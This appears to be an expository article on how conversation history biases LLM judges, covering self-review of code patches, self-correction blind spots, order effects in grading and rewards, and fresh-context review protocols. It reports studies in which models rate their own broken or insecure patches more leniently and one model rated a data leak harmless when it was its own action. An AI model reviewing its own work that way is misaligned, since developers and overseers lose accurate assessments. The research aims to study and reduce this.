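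In the conversations, all three models have higher errors on odd turns than on even ones. Harshavardhan describes Gemini's error as flat at about 0.333, but that is true only of turns 1, 3 and 5. Models from three different companies are unlikely to show the same pattern by nature. Perhaps some follow-ups drew replies that didn't restate the answer, and the scoring counted those as wrong. The study's data and code are public, so someone could check this by marking the answers again without knowing which turn they came from.

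A more direct test for a judge would be to change its stated confidence. A researcher could take a first reply that ends "I am 90% sure", replace the figure with 60% in half of the conversations, and ask the judge to grade the item again and state its confidence. If the judge's new confidence shifts toward 60% in the edited conversations, it is anchoring on the number in its earlier reply rather than reassessing the item.

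## Judging work the model produced in the same conversation

Suppose a coding agent writes a patch, and the developer then asks in the same chat whether it is ready to merge. The patch being judged is already in the conversation, in an assistant message that follows the original request, any abandoned drafts and, with some models, the hidden reasoning behind them. The developer only has to send one short message. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can also be cheaper, because the reviewer can reuse the cached processing of the conversation.

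The model may judge its own patch too leniently. It could do so for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Why a model might go easy on its own work

The model may favor its own style even in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues cite research that attributes this preference to familiarity: models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, which includes their own.

Alternatively, the model's judgment may be biased because the conversation marks the work as its own. This self-attribution bias should disappear when the same patch appears in a user message in a new conversation.

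The record of how the model produced the work could also mislead it. If the model wrote early on that a list would never be empty, that assumption is still in the context when it reviews the code that relies on it.

| Possible reason | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for its own style | Ratings of its own work and another model's, in fresh contexts | The quality of the work, with no sign of who wrote it |
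| Self-attribution | The same work in an assistant message and in a user message | The judge, the text and the other messages |
| Misleading production history | Reviews with and without the earlier conversation | The judge, the text and the kind of message that holds it |

Most comparisons of self-review with review in a fresh session change both the conversation history and how the work is labeled. If the fresh session finds more errors, we can't tell which change caused the difference.

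Self-review is not always lenient. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and then review its solutions. The reviewer received only the problem and the solution. Gemini rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers (35%), whereas gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rejected one. Gemini also caught more of the wrong answers, 85% compared with 56%. It was stricter with its own work than gpt-oss-20b was, the opposite of what we would expect if it preferred its own style.

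The experiment has some weaknesses. Tanveer cut each solution to its last 2,000 characters to stay within a rate limit, so Gemini may have mistaken missing steps for errors. Tanveer also counted gpt-oss-20b's unreadable reviews, 16% of its total, as acceptances, which makes that model look more lenient than it was.

### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested self-attribution on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In their code-correctness experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark whose official tests show whether a patch works. The researchers chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that many patches would be broken. The models then rated the patches from 0 to 10 in three arrangements.

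| Arrangement | Where the patch appears | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In a user message in a new context | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | In an assistant message, before the user asks for a rating | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the ratings separate working patches from broken ones. If we pick one of each at random,

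AUROC = P(working patch has the higher rating) + ½ × P(ratings are equal)

A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always rates the working patch higher gets 1. The reported values mean that the judge orders a random pair wrongly about 1% of the time at baseline, 8% in the previous-turn arrangement and 11% in the same-turn arrangement, counting each tie as half an error.

AUROC doesn't measure leniency as such. Suppose two working patches score 8 and 9 and two broken ones score 3 and 6, so the AUROC is 1. Adding a point to every score leaves the AUROC at 1, but one broken patch now passes if the pass mark is 7. If the judge instead adds three points to the broken patches only, they score 6 and 9. The working patch then scores higher in two of the four pairs, the same in one and lower in one, so the AUROC falls to 0.625.

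The fall that Khullar and colleagues report is uneven in this way. When GPT-5 rated patches as its own, its ratings of broken patches rose more than its ratings of working ones. This may be partly because a working patch already rated 9 has little room to rise. The cause hardly matters to a developer, since the review is supposed to stop broken patches.

In the paper's other scenarios, self-attribution made one judge five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

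### What the 0.99 compares

The paper uses 0.99 in two ways. One passage gives it as the baseline for models rating their own patches in a fresh context. On that reading, the same model is judge and author in every condition, and the drop to 0.92 or 0.89 comes from where the patch appears.

A later passage reports 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches in the previous-turn and same-turn arrangements, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 when GPT-5 rates its own. The judge also changes in this comparison, so the gap could just mean that Claude is better at spotting faults in GPT-5's code. Both passages cite the same figure, which shows these two judges.

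Both statements could be true, because several conditions might round to 0.99. But the methods section says the paper presents no same-turn results for work by another model, while the later passage gives such a result. The AUROC values also come without margins of error.

Khullar and colleagues also compared each judge's average ratings of the same patches across arrangements, and the judges generally rated their own patches as more correct in the self-attributing ones. This evidence for the bias doesn't depend on the drop of 7 to 10 points. How much the bias harms a judge's ability to tell good patches from bad ones is uncertain, and the drop is only a provisional estimate until someone publishes the AUROC for each judge and arrangement.

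### Why "you wrote this" had little effect

Khullar and colleagues tried the simplest way to create self-attribution, which is to tell the judge that it wrote the patch. In a fresh context, they showed the judge an insecure patch and said that the judge had written it, that another model had written it, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions typically stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale.

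This may be because the patch was still in a user message. The material models are given to examine mostly appears in user messages, and a sentence about who wrote the patch doesn't change that. The judge also has no memory of writing the patch, so it can't confirm that it did.

Khullar and colleagues found that when a patch appeared in an earlier assistant message, ratings mostly rose much less if another model had written it than if the judge had. The full effect seems to require both that the judge wrote the patch and that the conversation presents it as the judge's own. The researchers infer that models recognize their own answers in some way, but they don't identify how.

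According to an appendix, the judge in these cross-model tests was told that a different model had produced the work, a detail missing from the main text. If so, the label may account for some of the difference. In the quiz experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma stopped sticking to a visible first answer once the researchers attributed it to another model. An explicit label might weaken self-attribution that the conversation has already created, even if a label can't create it on its own.

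### Tests on fixed examples

To check a self-review prompt, a developer will probably collect patches with known faults, insert them as assistant messages and count how many the judge catches. People or other models wrote those patches, so the judge may show little or no self-attribution bias. In the code-correctness experiment, this kind of test gave the AUROC of 0.99. A developer who set the pass mark from that result would let through more broken patches than expected once the model began reviewing its own.

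Fixed examples can even suggest the opposite bias. Khullar and colleagues had all ten models rate the harmfulness of pre-written essays. When the conversation presented the essays as the model's own, three models rated them more favourably, by up to 0.74 points, and seven rated them more harshly, by up to 2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B. To find out how a model treats its own patches, the developer has to let it write them, label them by running the tests, and compare its ratings in the original conversation with its ratings of the same patches in a fresh one.

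Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend reasoning about insecure code and found no consistent trend in its bias. Longer reasoning may just produce more arguments for the patch, because it continues a conversation in which the model wrote that patch. In some cases the bias did shrink with longer reasoning, and the researchers suggest this was because the exchange then looked less like the model's own uninterrupted work. The test covered only one model and one task.

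### Errors that models correct only in other people's work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied a simpler case in which the model continues after an error instead of rating a finished piece of work. The benchmark contains trivial questions, maths word problems with planted errors, and harder maths solutions with errors that language models really made. Tsui put each error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The "self-correction blind spot" is

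1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error from the user)

The blind spot is 0% if the error's position makes no difference and 100% if the model corrects only the user's errors. On the word problems, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 65.2% when the error came from the user and 1.9% when it was in the model's reply, a blind spot of 97%. The average blind spot over 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models in the study, averaged 41.4%. Even on the trivial questions, it corrected nearly all of the user's errors but only 43% of those in its own reply.

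This shows that the models often failed to correct errors they were able to correct. But 64.5% isn't the share of mistakes that a self-review would miss, because the model can end its reply after "The answer is 3", whereas an error in a user's message requires some response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of role from that of position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship.

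Asking the model to review its answer might remove much of the problem by itself, because the model then has to write something about that answer. Adding just the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui didn't test a separate review request, so we don't know whether it would work as well.

Tsui also examined two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, and found that their internal states differed consistently depending on whether an error was their own or the user's. Shifting Llama's internal state towards the "user" side, without changing the text, raised its accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A shift of the same size in a random direction left accuracy below 3%. This fits the finding that stating who wrote a patch matters less than where it appears, since the model evidently tracks a message's role separately from its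 content.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. Tsui attributes this to the examples that teach models to reason, which are full of corrections, whereas ordinary training conversations contain almost none. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. By contrast, reasoning didn't help Claude Sonnet 4, but the tasks differ. Tsui's models had to fix a wrong answer, usually one that someone else had planted, while Claude had to rate the risk of code it had written itself. A reasoning model may be good at fixing wrong answers and still rate its own code too leniently.

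Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the problems were probably too hard for models of this size, but leaving out the olympiad-level questions in one benchmark raised the correction rate only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Presenting an error as someone else's therefore led to some corrections, but these models still left most of their mistakes uncorrected.

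### Cross-Context Review and its correction

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the remedy of pasting the finished work into a new session and asking for a review there. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each received five planted errors, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

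Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a review reports four problems and two of them match the five errors planted in the work, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. The table gives averages over all usable reviews. The precision and recall figures and the separate runs come from a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026).

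| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

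The first version of the paper gave the single same-session review an F1 of 24.6% and concluded, from tests of run 1 alone, that a fresh session was significantly better than every alternative. Song then audited the records and found that 92% of the problem descriptions in the third run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Since nobody could confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output, Song excluded the run. This raised the average F1 to 27.1%, and the remaining 1.5-point gap with the fresh session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The single same-session review found slightly more of the planted errors but also raised more false alarms.

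The revised version withdraws the wider claim and keeps only the advantage of a fresh review over a second review in the same session (28.6% against 21.7%, p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). Song's own *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) still repeats the original claim, stating that the experiment demonstrated the benefit of separate sessions.

Even the surviving difference should be treated with some caution, because it varied widely between runs. The fresh review led by 18.5 points in run 1 and by 2.5 in run 2, but trailed by 0.2 in run 3. The significance test averages the runs for each piece of work, so it shows that the lead was consistent across the 30 pieces, but not that it would recur in new runs.

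The wording of the second request is also a problem because, according to the experiment's script, it asked the model to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. A model that obeyed would leave out the errors it had already reported, and this alone would lower the score of its second list. Counting all the errors found across both reviews is fairer. In run 1, the two same-session reviews together matched 53 of the 150 planted errors, while pairs of fresh reviews matched between 45 and 64, depending on which runs Song combined.

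The fresh and same-session reviews also differed in language, which confounds the comparison. The revised paper describes the fresh reviews as English and the same-session reviews as Korean, but according to the follow-up, only 20 of the 30 fresh reviews in run 1 were in English. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh session. But the scoring software matches keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors, which would count against English reviews. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The software can also credit a finding that names the right line but describes the wrong problem.

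Finally, the experiment tested self-attribution only loosely. The script pasted the work into a user message even in the same-session reviews, and the errors were planted afterwards in separate sessions. If self-attribution is strongest for a model's own text in an assistant message, as the SWE-bench results suggest, this design would probably miss it. The small gap between a fresh review and a single same-session review therefore doesn't show that self-review is safe.

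### What a fresh reviewer finds and misses

The follow-up also compares which errors the reviews found. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. The overlap averaged 59.9% between a fresh and a same-session review, 52.2% between two fresh reviews and 61.8% between two same-session reviews. So a new session changed the set of errors found no more than a rerun did. A fresh Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review overlapped less, at 46.1%. We would expect this if the model's weights determine most of what it overlooks.

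A fresh reviewer also lacks information that the conversation may contain. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured this loss on 47 software design documents, each with nine planted defects. The same Claude Opus model reviewed each document in new sessions, given either the document alone or the document and a conversation that the prompt presented as the model's own earlier discussion of the design.

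| Kind of defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Agreed decision missing from the document | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |

Farrag chose the defects in the last row so that a reader of the document couldn't detect them. In one example, the developer had agreed that chat commands should expire after 60 seconds, but the document gave five minutes. A reader who hadn't seen the conversation would have no reason to question the five-minute limit. Missing decisions are easier to notice because they can leave gaps. A reader who sees that the system logs events might ask how the tests avoid writing to the disk, even without knowing that the team had settled this.

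The conversation made no meaningful difference for errors visible in the document. This is the most direct evidence on whether production history misleads a reviewer. But another session had scripted the conversations, which stated each agreement plainly. A real history may contain abandoned ideas, mistaken assumptions, and the model's earlier reasons for thinking its work correct. The defects were also planted, so this test could miss a model's leniency towards its own mistakes.

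A fresh session is still better for a second review of a coding agent's patch. It avoids the setup in which Khullar and colleagues found the bias, and no study here shows that it makes visible errors harder to find. Their experiment supports using a fresh session more than Song's does. A fresh session will not reliably catch a misunderstanding that the model would repeat in any session. If the developer agreed on a 60-second limit in the original chat, the reviewer can enforce it only if someone includes the limit with the patch.

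## Consequences for training rewards and automated grading

An overly lenient review lets one bad patch through. If a developer trains a model on the same judge's scores, the model learns to write more of whatever the judge overrates. If a university uses the scores as marks, they go on students' records. In both cases, it matters what the judge had already read when it gave each score.

### Scalar reward models and written judges

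In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A program can calculate the reward if it can check the answer, as with many maths and coding problems. For an essay or medical advice, the reward usually comes from another model.

A scalar reward model takes the prompt and one response as input and outputs a single number. *RRC* (2026) notes that developers design such models to score individual responses. The model never writes a verdict, so an earlier verdict can't influence it unless someone puts that verdict in its input. It can have other faults, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit to superficial features such as length.

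A generative reward model is a judge that writes its verdict as text, which software then converts into a reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such judges generalized better than scalar reward models, which makes them harder for the model in training to exploit. Contamination becomes a risk when one prompt contains several candidates, when the judge applies a whole rubric in one reply, or when a revision loop carries the last score into the next round. If each call contains one response and one criterion, the judge has no more of its own history in context than a scalar model does.

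### What the judges see in documented set-ups

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents and uses a judge that receives the query, one response and a single criterion, and returns a score from 0 to 4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls scoring each criterion separately the standard choice for rubric rewards.

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring responses while training a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, with 16 responses to each prompt and GPT-4o mini as the judge. In one version, the judge evaluated each criterion independently and software added up the weighted results. In the other, simpler version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall. This doesn't show that a halo effect is harmless, because a judge that gives only one rating has no earlier criterion score to copy. The researchers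 also set the weights for the first version by hand, and those weights may have been poor.

Nemotron 3 Nano's judge compares two responses per call. The model in training writes 16 responses to each prompt, and comparing every pair would take 120 calls. NVIDIA instead arranges the responses in a circle and compares each one with the next, which takes 16 calls. In each call, the judge scores each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the two. A response's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons.

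The circle puts each response first in one match and second in the other, so position bias should roughly cancel. But a response between two excellent neighbours may get a different reward from an equally good one between two poor neighbours. Unlike a ranking, an individual helpfulness score shouldn't depend on the other response. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge but compares every pair, which largely removes the effect of which neighbours a response gets but requires many more comparisons.

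There are good reasons to show a judge several responses together. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tournament-GRPO* that a judge can tell which of two similar reports is better more reliably than it can give each a well-calibrated score. They shuffled eight responses, had a judge pick winners from groups of two or four, and advanced the winners to further rounds. After two passes through the training data, models trained this way scored between 46.0 and 55.1 on a benchmark of research reports. Models trained on separate scores got 32.1 to 50.7, and one trained on all pairwise comparisons got 50.6. The advantage is uncertain because the results varied widely and showed no clear relationship to the number of repeated tournaments. The judge that supplied the rewards also graded the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

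*RightDiff* (2026) gives the prompts for a teacher model whose judgments help train other judges. The teacher compares two responses on every rubric item in one reply, then makes an overall decision in a later step with those verdicts in context. The paper describes the criteria as judged independently, but the teacher writes each verdict after the first with the earlier ones in its context. The overall decision is meant to depend on the verdicts, so their influence on it isn't contamination. But if a halo effect distorts the verdicts, a judge trained on them might learn the distortion, and giving that judge a fresh context would not remove it.

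| Set-up | What the judge reads in one call | Earlier verdicts in view |
|---|---|---|
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | One response, one criterion | None |
| Gunjal and colleagues, single rating | One response, whole rubric | None |
| Comparison with a reference, as in *RRC* | One response and a reference response | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Two or four responses and a rubric | None from earlier rounds |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | The conversation and two responses | The first score, when it writes the second |
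| *RightDiff* | Two responses, whole rubric | Verdicts on earlier criteria |

None of these set-ups scores responses one after another in a growing conversation, so the contamination in the code-review example is not a documented problem in training. It would become a problem if a developer sent a whole group of responses through the same chat to save calls.

### Rewards relative to the group

Many of these systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others for the same prompt. If rᵢ is the reward for response i, its advantage is

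Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge adds 0.1 to every score, the mean also rises by 0.1, the standard deviation stays the same, and no advantage changes. GRPO can therefore work with a judge that is too harsh or too lenient, provided the judge shifts every score in the group by the same amount.

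An error that depends on the order of judging doesn't cancel out. Suppose a judge scores three answers in one conversation, and their true scores, in order, are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.55. Each score after the first moves 40% of the way from the true score to the previous recorded score. The second answer then gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, and the third gets 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.594, so the second outscores the third even though the third is better. The 40% is an illustrative figure, not a measured effect.

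| Answer | True score | True advantage | Recorded score | Recorded advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | +1.40 | 0.900 | +1.38 |
| Second | 0.50 | −0.84 | 0.660 | −0.44 |
| Third | 0.55 | −0.56 | 0.594 | −0.94 |

The second answer, the worst of the three, now outranks the third because it came straight after the best. Training would therefore discourage the third answer about twice as strongly as the second. The best answer's advantage hardly changes, so a developer who checked only whether it won would miss the error.

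Shuffling the answers helps because only two of the six possible orders swap the two weaker answers in the ranking. Averaged over all six orders, the recorded scores are 0.80, 0.56 and 0.59. This ranking is correct, but each gap is only 60% of its true size. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the shrinkage, so these averages give exactly the true advantages. A judge that reads the group in one random order per prompt will still make errors, but they won't consistently favour one kind of answer.

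A fixed order is more dangerous. If the software judged responses in the order they finished, short ones would usually come first, and training could end up rewarding or punishing length. *RankBuffer* (2026) guards against this kind of problem in its ranking-based comparisons by randomizing the order of candidates with a formula that includes the training step. It also judges each pairwise match in both orders.

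### Revision loops

In a revision loop, one model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the writer revises it until it passes. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics describes several such systems. In TICK, for example, a model turns an instruction into a yes/no checklist and uses the results to refine its answer. The writer needs those results to revise the draft. The judge doesn't need them to score the new draft, but they stay in its context when every round takes place in a single chat.

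Take a draft whose true score is 0.7, with a pass mark of 0.65. The judge misreads it the first time and gives it 0.4. Suppose the writer's revisions make no difference to its quality, and the judge again moves each score 40% of the way towards the last one:

- Second score: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58
- Third score: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.652

The draft passes on its third reading, whereas a fresh judge that read it correctly would have passed it on the second. The scores also rise because the first error is fading, which makes it look as though the revisions are working. After k further rounds, 0.4ᵏ of the original error remains, so each score partly reflects earlier scores in the conversation.

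The influence of earlier scores on later ones hurts training if the reward is the score after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose two drafts are both worth 0.7, but the judge first gave one 0.4 and the other 0.6. After one more round, their scores are 0.58 and 0.66. In a GRPO group, that 0.08 gap would count as a difference in quality.

In a revision loop, the judge is also likely to score drafts too low, because drafts are resubmitted only after they fail, and failing scores lowered the next score for most of the judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. A developer may then pay for extra revisions, which could make a good draft worse.

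### Marking students one after another

When a teacher pastes a whole class's reports into one chat, the context grows with every report, so each student in a sense gets a different judge. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, using 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. They had Grok-4.1-Fast mark the reports independently, then in sequence with the earlier interactions in its context, in both ascending and descending order of file name. They ran each condition three times and averaged the marks.

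| Conditions compared | Difference in marks | Agreement on relative standing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and ascending | p < 0.001 | 0.374 |
| Independent and descending | p < 0.001 | 0.511 |
| Ascending and descending | p = 0.151 | 0.532 |

The last column is an intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the students kept the same relative standing. This study's version ignores shifts that affect everyone equally, so the low values mean that the history changed some students' marks more than others'. Repeated independent runs agreed better, at 0.67 or above, but that figure comes from single runs on all 180 of the course's reports, so it is not exactly comparable.

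The two orders produced no significant difference in the overall level of marks, but the order could still have hurt individual students, because some students' gains can cancel out others' losses.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the history moved marks away from human judgment, but the evidence is thin. The model's bottom 20% included 42% of the reports that teaching assistants had marked low when it marked reports independently, 33% when it marked them in ascending order and 25% in descending order. These percentages fit a total of 12 low-marked reports, so the model found five, four and three of them. The study also had no neutral history of the same length, so the amount of text may have mattered more than the earlier marks.

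Order affects human markers too. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, analyzed 67,500 English essays from a Chinese university entrance exam, which a computer had randomly assigned to 88 markers. An essay scored 0.59 points higher (out of 20) when four of the marker's previous nine scores were high than when only one was. This looks like assimilation, though a marker who became more lenient for an hour or two could produce the same pattern. The pattern was weaker among more experienced markers.

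Earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues review mostly found contrast instead. In one, college students gave mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that contrast is typical of inexperienced people marking a few essays, while tired professionals who mark semi-automatically tend towards assimilation. AI judges also show both effects, so it isn't safe to correct their scores by assuming the bias runs in one direction.

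Order effects are most unfair when the order is always the same, because the same people lose marks each time. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) studied a university that used Canvas, a learning platform that lists students' work by surname. Work that a person graded 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces, after adjustment for factors such as students' earlier grades. Students with surnames late in the alphabet therefore tended to lose marks, and the pattern reversed when graders worked from Z to A. The Hechinger Report puts the loss for surnames from U to Z at about 0.6 points out of 100.

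The effect is small for one assignment, but the same students lose out each time. An AI judge doesn't get tired, but a script that feeds it an alphabetical class list in one conversation could create the same kind of disadvantage. Randomizing the order for each assignment would at least spread it across students.

### Error bars and rankings in benchmarks

A benchmark's margin of error is usually calculated as if the judge's verdicts on different answers were independent. If a judge passes 60 out of 100 answers, this gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. Now suppose it judged the answers in four conversations of 25, and the shared history gave verdicts in the same conversation a correlation of 0.05. The effective number of independent verdicts is then 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.05) = 11.4 per conversation, or about 45 for the whole benchmark. This raises the standard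 error to 7.3 points and the 95% margin from about 10 points to about 14.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that, with human marks, an analysis that ignores which scores belong together will underestimate the standard errors and find too many significant effects. Contrast can instead make such an analysis overestimate the standard errors. A judge that avoids streaks gives each conversation a similar mix of passes and fails, so the pass rate varies less than it would with independent verdicts.

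If the answers stay in the same order, every run of the benchmark contains much the same order effects. The results then agree more closely than they should, and repeating the benchmark won't reveal the problem. The developer has to shuffle the answers between runs to see how much the order matters.

Rankings can also depend on which answers share a conversation. Suppose model X's answers are all worth 0.8 and model Y's are all worth 0.6, and the judge again moves each score 40% of the way towards the previous one. If it judges each model in a separate conversation, X leads by 0.20. If it alternates between them in one long conversation, X's scores settle at about 0.74 and Y's at 0.66, so the lead falls to less than 0.09. Random errors in the scores could easily erase this smaller lead. A leaderboard that judged some models alone and others side by side would therefore not compare them fairly,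 even with the same judge and rubric.

The same dependence makes it hard to track progress during training. Yang and colleagues warn that their tournament rewards can't show whether a model is still improving, because each response competes against others from the same changing model.

### Would a detailed rubric protect the marks?

If a rubric left the judge little to decide, earlier verdicts might have little influence. Jhen-Ke Lin's *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, from August 2026, gives some reason to think so. Six inexpensive judges, versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 with different amounts of reasoning, graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores. Differences between judges explained only 0.2%, far less than in Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays. More expensive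 judges, including Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same scores as the cheap ones.

The judges' reliability depended mostly on having the official answer. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the rubric's criteria and levels but kept the official answer, and reliability stayed at about 0.88 on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. Similarly, Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained with rubrics that another model had written from reference answers scored 35.9% on a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answers.

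Lin didn't test whether an earlier score or a run of verdicts could shift later marks, and agreement between judges can't show whether this happens. If all six judges first read the same ten failing answers and each then took a tenth off the next mark, they would still agree perfectly. The analysis would attribute the lost tenth to the answer itself, and the judges' share of the variance would stay just as low.

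An official answer probably offers some protection. Temkit's histories shifted verdicts more when the judge was unsure, and the judge has little room for doubt when the student's number matches the one in the key. Criteria and levels alone may not be enough, because a scale with defined bands didn't prevent anchoring in most of the judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested.

Many of the tasks that most need an AI judge have no official answer. Eight of Lin's 24 questions had none. On the essays, the judges barely distinguished between the six writers, even with a 26-level rubric. No human marked the essays, so we can't tell whether the writers were equally good.

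A direct test would have the judges grade the same answers after a run of full marks, after a run of zeros, and in a fresh context, each time with and without the official answer. If the official answer protects the judge from contamination, the gap between grades given after full marks and those given after zeros should shrink when it is present. Most of the material for this test already exists, since the exams and grading reports are public.

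## Fresh-context protocols, their tests and their costs

An earlier verdict can't influence the next one if the judge never sees it. Keeping it out takes little programming, because the software just builds a new list of messages for each item instead of adding to the old one. But earlier verdicts can still reach the judge through stored conversations, metadata or the item itself, so a protocol has to keep them out of those too.

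### The protocol

1. Write down everything that should affect the verdict, such as the rubric, the official answer and any agreed requirements, and send the same instructions with every item.
2. Start a new conversation for each item, with no link to an earlier response.
3. Remove earlier scores, attempt numbers and labels such as "revised draft".
4. Put the item in a user message, even if the judge wrote it.
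5. Ask about one criterion per call if people will use the separate scores.
6. For a second opinion, send the same messages to a different model without the first verdict, and let software combine the two.
7. Save the exact messages, the model version, the settings and the whole reply.

| Step | Contamination it removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Assimilation, contrast and copying at a re-query | Mistakes the model repeats in every fresh call |
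| No earlier scores or attempt numbers | Anchoring | Clues in the item, such as "I have fixed the bug you found" |
| Item in a user message | Self-attribution bias | The model's preference for its own style |
| One criterion per call | The influence of one written score on the next | An overall impression that the judge forms again in each call |
| Blind second judge | Copying of the first verdict | Errors that both models share |

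Nobody can check the other steps without the saved messages, though saving them doesn't itself remove contamination. The log should include settings that affect the judge's input, such as whether OpenAI's models carry over hidden reasoning from a stored response.

*Autorubric*, the grading framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, already works much like this. It also shuffles the answer options, using a saved seed so that a rerun produces the same prompts. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a judge's written reasons are after-the-fact rationalizations, so the saved input is the first place to look for what influenced a verdict.

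How much step 5 helps depends on the task. The same researchers found no overall gain in accuracy from separate calls, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports large losses when judges evaluating coding agents' work checked several criteria in one call. Kimi K2.6's overall score fell by 20 points with two criteria per call, and GLM-5.1's fell by 35 with five. On research reports, most losses were under 5 points, and one judge improved slightly. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made a small Qwen judge more permissive.

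A verdict from a fresh context is not necessarily more accurate. Xie and Alanwar adjusted the pass mark so that batches passed as many items as single calls did, then compared individual verdicts with the majority over thirteen random batches. Fresh verdicts differed from that majority on 10.4% of items, and verdicts from one further batch differed on 11.0%. By this measure, judging an item alone gives about as typical a verdict as judging it in any one batch. The advantage of a fresh context is that every item gets the same one, so one student's mark can't depend on another student's work.

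### An audit that needs no correct answers

A team that already runs its judge in one long conversation can measure the effect without human labels. The team takes about 1,000 items from its logs and has the judge assess each one five times with its usual settings.

| Run | What comes before the item |
|---|---|
| Fresh | Only the instructions |
| Fresh again | Only the instructions |
| Real history | The instructions, with the earlier items and verdicts from the log |
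| Reversed history | The same items, with every earlier verdict reversed |
| Filler | The instructions and an equally long series of trivia questions and answers |

The team then calculates

excess flip rate = flip rate between history and fresh − flip rate between the two fresh runs

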